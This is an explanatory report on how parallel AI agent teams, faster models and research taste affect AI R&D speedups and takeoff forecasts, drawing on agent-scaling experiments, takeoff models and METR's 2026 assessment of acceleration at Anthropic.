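Eight workers passed the single worker's 72-hour score between three and 24 hours into the run, at least three times sooner. But doubling the workforce from four to eight made almost no difference to the score after the first day, even though it doubled the number of experiments. Each score has a standard error of three to four points, so a small gain could have gone undetected.

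Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for one, two, four and eight workers. The score P after t hours with N workers is

P(N,t) = 100 × g/(g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

The formula matches the measured scores only if the logarithms are base 10. Because g depends on the logarithms of time and the number of workers, each additional hour or worker adds less to g than the one before. Two groups get the same score whenever the product of their two logarithms is the same, so the formula can be used to calculate how many hours extra workers save.

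| Workers | Hours to match one worker's 72-hour score | Total worker-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 18.6 | 37 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 31 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 35 |
| 100 (extrapolated) | 1.3 | 132 |
| 1,000 (extrapolated) | 0.75 | 754 |

According to the formula, eight workers reach the target almost 17 times sooner than one, a larger speedup than Amdahl's law allows for any serial fraction. By the third day, the single worker is improving very slowly, perhaps because it keeps refining a mediocre approach. A group that starts with a wider range of solutions is less likely to get stuck. Similarly, a second copy of the earlier search programs was valuable because a single copy occasionally had a bad run. The gain is smaller for an easier target. Eight workers match one worker's three-hour score in about 42 minutes, which is 4.3 times sooner.

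The extrapolated rows deserve little trust. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula in which the score approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, however little time they have. In the table, a million workers reach the target in 19 minutes, although training a single model for one of these competitions can take hours. The formula has no minimum time, so it cannot show whether Amdahl's ceiling exists or where it is. It also predicts that eight workers will score about four points higher than four workers after 24 and 72 hours, but the measured scores do not show this gap.

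Switching to a better AI model saved as much time as adding many workers. The eight workers scored 71.7 after three hours with Google's Gemini 3.1. They had needed 24 hours to reach about the same score with Gemini 3.0.

The system also depends heavily on reliable scoring. Normally a separate program grades each solution on data that the workers never see. When eight workers graded their own solutions, they scored 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one worker with independent grading. After 72 hours their score had fallen to 56.3, seven points behind the single worker. Every experiment in this section could score the final work automatically. Without such scoring, adding workers could produce more wrong results without getting closer to a good one.

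### Up to a hundred agents on one task

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested the largest groups of agents. The study used more than 8,000 agent runs on 12 tasks, including making chip programs faster, filling in missing proofs and locating a source of groundwater pollution. The agents usually had 12 hours, and most ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

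The researchers compared three ways to use up to 100 agents. In the first, the agents worked alone and a scoring program kept the best result. In the second, they formed one large team that shared notes on a forum. In the third, they formed separate teams of ten, each with its own forum, and the scoring program kept the best team's result.

Agents working alone soon reached diminishing returns. On every task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 agents achieved over a single agent. Results for four of the tasks show that teams of ten kept improving for longer.

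| Task | Average agent | Best of 10 agents | Best of 100 agents | Average team of ten | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing proofs, percentage completed | 3.5 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 54.8 |
| Classifying items in a network, out of 100 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 81.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 |
| Attention program, runs per millisecond | 7.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Text-generation program, tokens per millisecond | 0.72 | 1.77 | 2.36 | 1.33 | 2.16 |

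Across all 12 tasks, teams of ten scored on average 10% higher than separate agents when each method used ten agents, and 27% higher when each used 100. Text generation was one of two exceptions, because most attempts failed completely. Teammates therefore had little useful to share, and making more separate attempts helped more.

Ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team that large. The team of 100 also scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks, and on two of them it scored lower than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

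The forum posts suggest that this happened because agents copied one another. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes, and agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Copying spreads a good idea quickly through a small team, but it can lead a hundred agents to settle on one approach. The evidence for the largest teams is thin because each task had only one or two runs with 100 agents. Their forum also held thousands of posts, and its index listed only unread posts and the newest hundred.

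This part of the study resembles the experiment Trammell proposed to find where extra agents stop helping. In a single team with a forum, extra agents had stopped helping by the time there were 100. Dividing the same agents into ten teams made them more useful, so the limit came partly from how they were organized, or, in Trammell's terms, their parallelization technology.

### Why the best of many attempts improves slowly

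Wang and colleagues explain the diminishing returns with a short formula. Suppose the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ (sigma), which measures how widely the scores vary. The expected best of N attempts is then roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The square root and the logarithm come from how quickly high scores become rare. The best of N attempts is usually close to the score that only one attempt in N exceeds. On a bell curve, the chance of scoring more than x standard deviations above average falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N).

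The approximation is too high for groups of this size. For 100 attempts, it gives a best score 3.03 standard deviations above average, but the exact figure is 2.51. The exact figure is 1.54 for ten attempts and about 3.24 for a thousand. The first nine extra agents therefore add 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 add 0.97, and the next 900 add 0.73.

On the network task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The exact figures predict 81.7 for the best of 100 agents, and the measured score was 81.5. The best of a thousand separate agents would score only about 90, below the 95.1 achieved by the best of ten teams of ten. The teams had fewer chances at an unusually high score, but their higher average of 79.0 more than made up for this.

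The formula describes the best result at a deadline, whereas the earlier waiting-time model gives the time until the first success. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, though they often did not. It correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks, but it could be badly wrong about the margin. For the attention program, it predicted that teams would lead by 0.8%, but they led by 40%.

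Extra agents can help less when the model is stronger. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams and separate agents tied on several tasks that were already easy for the model, though teams still did much better on some harder ones. GPT-5.6-sol, a much more capable model, scored high with little variation between runs, so repeated runs improved results little. On the missing proofs, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team of the smaller DeepSeek model. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, Wang and colleagues could run eight DeepSeek teams, which scored 52.0 against the five agents' 47.9. The teams won on four of the eight tasks where they made this comparison.

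### Agents that stop improving

Extra hours raised scores on the network task even less than extra agents did. The average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents working six hours each used the same total time as one working for 12, and the better of the two scored 57.6 on average. Sharing notes between the two made almost no difference.

On this task, adding a second agent helped far more than adding another six hours. Wang and colleagues varied session length on only one task, and they took both the six-hour and 12-hour scores from the same 12-hour runs. An agent told it had only six hours might have worked differently.

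An agent whose score has stopped rising may still be able to improve. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that agents make smaller and smaller changes as their record of past attempts grows. On a programming contest problem, they let stalled agents make 30 more attempts each. A single agent improved its score by 1.6%, and a communicating team of four improved by 1.4%. When the researchers instead erased everything except the best solution and restarted the agents from it, the single agent improved by 4.5% and the team by 9.2%, at a little over half the cost.

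Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a group of agents made its last improvement after 231 million tokens and went on to use a billion. The agents repeatedly declared their solution optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they ran no tools. Because current agents often waste long sessions, comparisons between adding agents and adding hours can make time look less valuable than it is.

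Tan and colleagues also compared four separate agents with one. On the contest problem, the four agents' best score was 21% higher on average, but on nanochat they did no better than the single agent. These comparisons held total spending fixed, so each of the four could spend only a quarter as much as the single agent. They therefore test how to divide a budget rather than what happens when a laboratory adds workers. The four agents might still have saved time on nanochat, since they could use up the same budget sooner by working at once.

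Much of the 21% came from avoiding bad runs. The single agent's scores varied widely over three runs, and its best score was only 5% below the best score from the parallel runs.

### Duplicated work and coordination

Agents without a way to divide the work often try the same things. Gao and colleagues ran six isolated agents on nanochat, and within their first two experiments, five of them found the same improvement, which was to halve the amount of text processed in each training step. The researchers estimate that about a third of the 50 experiments were duplicates. The agents that got further then made changes that were incompatible, so the group's best model was no better than the best individual agent's.

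Zhang and colleagues also found that workers repeatedly built the same feature when the Advisor stopped assigning experiments. In four comparisons, removing the assignments reduced further progress by 10% to 84%. Agents that choose their own work can still duplicate it even when they post their plans. In another system the researchers tested, two agents built the same feature from the same starting point, then overlapped again on the next one even though one had posted a note claiming it.

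A manager can also slow a group down. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned all the work, and on three tasks these teams scored lower than agents working alone. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned of one another's findings only through it. The Advisor in the other study was also an intermediary between workers, but each worker ran several trials before it needed a new assignment, and the Advisor used less than 1% of the tokens. How often workers have to wait may explain the difference, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

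Sharing everything can also be harmful. When Zhang and colleagues let workers read the full history of experiments and everyone else's current solution, a full run ended at 1,336 cycles instead of about 1,112. The forum posts that helped small teams were much easier to use because agents labeled many of them as wins or failures.

Coordination also becomes harder as groups grow. Gao and colleagues tried teams of two, four, nine and 14 agents on three tasks, and the largest team was never the best. On a protein-binding task, the score fell from 0.87 with two agents to 0.51 with 14. These were mostly single runs, but the pattern is consistent with the poor results of Wang's largest teams.

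### Discoveries that build on earlier ones

Agents can make progress on most of these tasks through many small improvements, so the results provide little evidence about long chains of dependent discoveries. In a few cases, though, agents got further by building on one another's work. On the attention program, the scores of agents working separately clustered just below 12, and the best of 100 reached 11.8. Eight of the ten teams beat that score.

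Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested sharing more directly by running eight workers that could not see one another's solutions or their own earlier ones. After three hours these workers scored 54.7, against 41.3 for the usual single worker. After 72 hours the gap had nearly closed, with scores of 65.2 and 63.5. Eight workers that could improve and combine shared solutions reached 76.0. Without a way to build on earlier work, the extra workers mainly sped up progress to a level that one worker would reach anyway.

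The number of rounds that agents need gives some idea of how long these chains are. In the nanochat experiments, teams of two, four and nine agents ended with almost identical results. Gao and colleagues calculated that if all agents in a team acted at the same time, these teams would need about 26, 10 and 8 rounds, respectively. Going from four agents to nine would therefore save only about two rounds. Fourteen agents would finish in about four rounds, but their result was worse.

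Each round in these experiments is short, and the longest run described above took 98 hours. The nine-agent team accepted 11 improvements, each tested with a five-minute training run. Even if the 11 improvements had to be made one after another, their training runs would take only 55 minutes. If each training run took two months, the same sequence would take 22 months.

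## How the choice of framing changes takeoff estimates

Suppose an AI milestone is ten years of human research away, and automation gives the laboratory 1,000 times as many workers, each as skilled and fast as its current staff. Depending on the formula, the milestone arrives in less than four days or more than seven months.

| Assumption | Speedup | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, s = 5% | 19.6 | 6.1 months |
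| Scaled speedup, s' = 5%, applied to the milestone by mistake | 950 | 3.8 days |
| Parallelization exponent λ = 0.4 | 16 | 7.6 months |
| Parallelization exponent λ = 0.6 | 63 | 1.9 months |
| Amdahl's law, s = 5%, with every step also ten times faster | 196 | 19 days |

In the first row, six months of the ten years are spent on steps that extra workers cannot shorten. The other nine and a half years shrink to three and a half days.

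The second row uses a scaled speedup as if it shortened the time needed to reach a fixed milestone. A scaled speedup of 950 means that the laboratory could do 9,500 years' worth of research in ten years, not ten years' worth in four days. The laboratory could reach the original milestone in four days only if the milestone's serial fraction s were about 0.005%, meaning that less than five hours of the ten years of research consisted of steps that can't be divided.

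The estimates from the two exponents fall on either side of the Amdahl's law estimate, but unlike it, they keep shrinking as the workforce grows further. With a million times the workforce, Amdahl's law still gives six months, while a λ of 0.4 gives two weeks and a λ of 0.6 gives 22 hours.

The last row is the only one in which the workers are faster as well as more numerous, and it assumes that experiments speed up along with thinking. If half of the 5% of work that can't be divided among workers is waiting for experiments that still take as long as before, reaching the milestone takes 3.3 months instead of 19 days.

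### A fixed step in every generation

These calculations stop at one milestone. In a software intelligence explosion, each generation of AI does the research for the next, so a delay that looks small at first can later take up most of the time.

Suppose the research for a new generation of AI takes 12 months, the training run that follows takes three, and each generation does its research twice as fast as the last. The table compares a training run of fixed length with one that also halves in length with each generation.

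| Generation | Research | Total with a fixed three-month run | Total if the run also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 5 | 3 weeks | 3.8 months | 4 weeks |
| 10 | 17 hours | 3.0 months | 21 hours |

With the fixed run, ten generations take 54 months, and each later generation adds about three months. With the shrinking run, ten generations take 30 months and, by the same arithmetic, infinitely many would take barely longer. No real laboratory could achieve that, but the example illustrates Ord's point that acceleration depends on generations getting shorter.

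A fixed step still allows rapid progress if each generation improves enough. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has recently doubled in quality about every three months. If a new generation arrived every three months, making each one twice as good as the last would match that pace, and making each one eight times as good (three doublings) would triple it. A laboratory could achieve this by collecting more improvements before each run, much as Gustafson's engineers solve a larger problem in the same running time. It would have to find those improvements without training intermediate models, which is easier if the improvements are separable.

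Davidson and Houlden tested the shrinking case in a variant of their 2025 simulation. They assumed that whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, the laboratory also halves the length of its training runs. It uses one doubling of software quality to train a model of the same quality in half the time. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it now has to double six times. This changed their main probabilities by at most two percentage points.

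This result shows that shortening training costs little, provided that the laboratory can keep doing it. A two-month run would last less than two days after five halvings and about an hour and a half after ten. Since extra chips cannot shorten the serial steps in a run, Trammell thinks that this would take technological advances such as faster chips. More efficient algorithms could also help if they needed fewer training steps, but reducing only the work in each step would leave the number of steps unchanged.

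People can add fixed steps too. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand the systems, check their safety or assess legal risk. A one-month safety review of each new generation of systems would limit the laboratory to twelve generations a year, however fast its AI workers were.

### Copies and speed in Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing hardware constant. Their formula for the resulting jump in the rate of software progress can be written as

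initial speedup = (v × N^λ)^α

N is the number of copies per person and v is the serial speed of each copy. The exponent α measures the share of software progress that comes from researchers' labor, with the rest coming from computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden use 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ. With these values, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and 30 times the serial speed multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15.

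Serial speed contributes more because λ reduces the value of extra copies but not the value of faster ones. The next table applies the formula to other ways of dividing the same 900-fold increase in labor. Only the figure of 15 comes from Davidson and Houlden.

| Copies per person | Speed of each | Initial speedup, λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Human speed | 3.9 | 7.7 | 30 |
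| 30 | 30 times human speed | 11 | 15 | 30 |
| 9 | 100 times human speed | 16 | 19 | 30 |

If λ is 0.4, the laboratory makes about four times as much progress with nine very fast copies as with 900 at human speed. If λ is 1, dividing the same labor between more copies or faster ones makes no difference. The choice of λ therefore matters most in forecasts in which AI labor arrives as a large number of slow workers. Even if extra copies contributed nothing, the 30-fold increase in speed would still make progress 5.5 times as fast.

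Davidson and Houlden wrote that they knew of no good evidence for λ. They compared this formula's answer with surveys and other estimates, most of which fell between 5 and 28. They settled on a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

After the initial jump, better software increases the amount of AI labor and the feedback begins. Each doubling of software quality takes a different time from the one before, by a factor of

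2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the measure of returns to research from Eth and Davidson's argument. The quantity p is λ × α, or 0.3 at the median, and determines how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labor when the computing available for experiments stays fixed. The table shows how many times software must double before its pace of progress doubles, if r stays constant.

| Returns to research (r) | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
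|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (median) | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 3.6 (top of the range) | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

At the median values, software first doubles in about 11 days, and the next doubling takes only 3.4% less time. Software would have to improve a millionfold for the pace to double. In the simulation, r also falls as software nears its limits, which further weakens the acceleration. Most of the speed in a typical run therefore comes from the initial jump, and the more dramatic results occur only when r is high.

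The simulation gives these chances of compressing AI progress into a short period.

| Amount of progress, at recent rates | In a year or less | In four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These years count progress from both better software and more computing. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software research. They estimate a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in AI 2027. They leave out growth in computing power, which would speed progress up.

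The initial speedup has the most direct effect on these results. If it is twice as large, the whole explosion happens twice as fast. The choice between more copies and faster ones affects the forecast only through this initial speedup, because the simulation doesn't distinguish between them once it begins. An improvement that makes AI workers cheaper, faster or more capable counts as one doubling of software if it helps as much as doubling the number of copies. This keeps the model simple, but it also means that two laboratories with very different workforces can have the same forecast.

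Like the standard research equation, the simulation has no ceiling on how many workers can be useful at once.

### Coders, experiments and research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model* in 2025. The model treats writing the code for experiments and choosing which experiments to run as separate kinds of work. Its December 2025 version put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group expected less help from AI before that point.

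The model applies a λ of about 0.5 to coding labor, so a hundred times as many coders count as much as coders who work ten times as fast. It then combines this labor (L) with computing power (C) to get the rate at which the laboratory can run experiments:

experiment rate = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets the relative importance of computing. Jones uses the same kind of average for research tasks, with θ in place of ρ (rho). The model's median value for ρ is −0.155, which implies a much weaker bottleneck than the −1 of Amdahl's law.

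If computing and labor are given equal weights for illustration, having a thousand times as many coders makes experiments run about 4.5 times as fast. A thousandfold increase in serial speed makes them run 13 times as fast. In this part of the model, with a fixed supply of chips, even unlimited coding labor could raise the rate of experiments at most about 87-fold. That ceiling is far above the 2-fold limit that Amdahl's law would give for a job that is half computing.

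Research taste then determines how much the laboratory learns from each experiment. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and a 99.9th-percentile researcher's at 3.7, so each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI taste keeps improving, even far beyond any human's, as developers train models with more effective computing power.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says the AI Futures Model can forecast takeoff because it accounts for the effect of superhuman taste. METR's simpler model does not separate taste from software engineering, so METR uses it only to forecast when AI will reach human-level research ability. If superhuman taste makes AI development many times more efficient, takeoff could be faster than the simpler model implies.

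The AI Futures Model's takeoff forecast thus depends less on the number of workers than one might expect from comparing Amdahl and Gustafson. Someone pessimistic about λ can still expect a fast takeoff if taste improves quickly, and takeoff could still be slow despite excellent coordination among AI workers if choosing experiments stays difficult.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates how much AI had already sped up research at the company. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x.

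Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's successive models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

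The result depends on how METR analyzes the scores, and other reasonable choices gave speedups between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their actual abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The newest models also get nearly everything right on many of the tests, which leaves less room to measure further progress.

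Including unreleased models strengthened the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that data from public models alone could look like one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

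Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

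*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding in METR's assessment for the debate over parallel labor, but readers can't check which bottlenecks METR considered or how close they were.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimated how much larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

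Her calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress after allowing for the part of the acceleration that AI did not cause.

Researchers also need computing power to test their algorithms. If labor and experiments matter equally, as in Davidson and Houlden's formula, the labor required grows with the square of the speedup, so two to three times the algorithmic progress requires four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the higher pace, the labor required rises to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a labor gain of about 12 times, which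 is close to this estimate, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside, and stresses that this differs from giving each researcher a team of ten. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

Whether it could have done so depends on the framing. The next table starts with several workforces that would each produce a tenfold labor gain today. Each then grows to ten times as many workers, except the one in the first row, whose workers become ten times as fast.

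| Source of the gain | Increase needed for a tenfold gain | Gain after another tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Faster workers, with every step speeding up | 10 times the speed | 100 |
| More workers, scaled speedup with s' = 5% | 10.5 times as many | 100 |
| More workers, λ = 0.6 | 46 times as many | 40 |
| More workers, λ = 0.4 | 316 times as many | 25 |
| More workers, Amdahl's law with s = 5% | 19 times as many | 18 |
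| More workers, Amdahl's law with s = 10% | Impossible | |

All the possible rows fit today's observation, but they give very different forecasts. If labor and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress now runs at about three times the human-only rate. Another tenfold increase would raise that to ten times in the first row, but only to about four times under Amdahl's law with s at 5%. As before, the 100 in the scaled row measures how much more research gets done, not how much sooner a given piece of research finishes.

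METR's main measurement cannot distinguish these cases, because the index measures how quickly models improved, not what kind of labor improved them. Anthropic's AI workers became more capable over the same year, and the company could also have run more of them or had them finish tasks sooner. METR's earlier experiment on a fixed research task showed that better models alone can explain a large gain. Fully autonomous AI played a limited role in model training, which suggests that much of the gain came from making human researchers more productive, but any mixture of AI speed, numbers and quality could have done that.

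Separating the causes would require data on how long particular projects took with different numbers of agents, how much of that time was spent waiting for experiments, and whether a newer model did better with the same number of agents. Anthropic may already have such data. METR published no figures for individual stages of model training, and the bottleneck details that would be most useful are redacted.

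### What the measurement did to the forecasts

The assessment still changed many forecasts, because a model of takeoff has to fit the observed speedup whatever its cause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

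Lifland and colleagues then compared several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
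| Extending the labor gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date partly because it includes feedback from further automation, which the simple trends leave out. Its date also depends heavily on how recently the speedup began. When Lifland and colleagues kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, its dates moved later, because those runs had been accelerating more slowly.

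All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo expected one sooner than any of his colleagues did, and he put the chance that it would arrive before 2029 at only 50%. The group's estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

These dates depend heavily on one company's acceleration. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so that result would have surprised him much less.

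Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Changing λ, assuming faster improvement in research taste, or changing the balance between labor and computing could each make the model reproduce the 1.7-fold speedup, but each would imply a different takeoff. For example, a higher λ would make the next increase in the number of AI workers more valuable, whereas better taste would speed up research even if the number of workers stayed the same.
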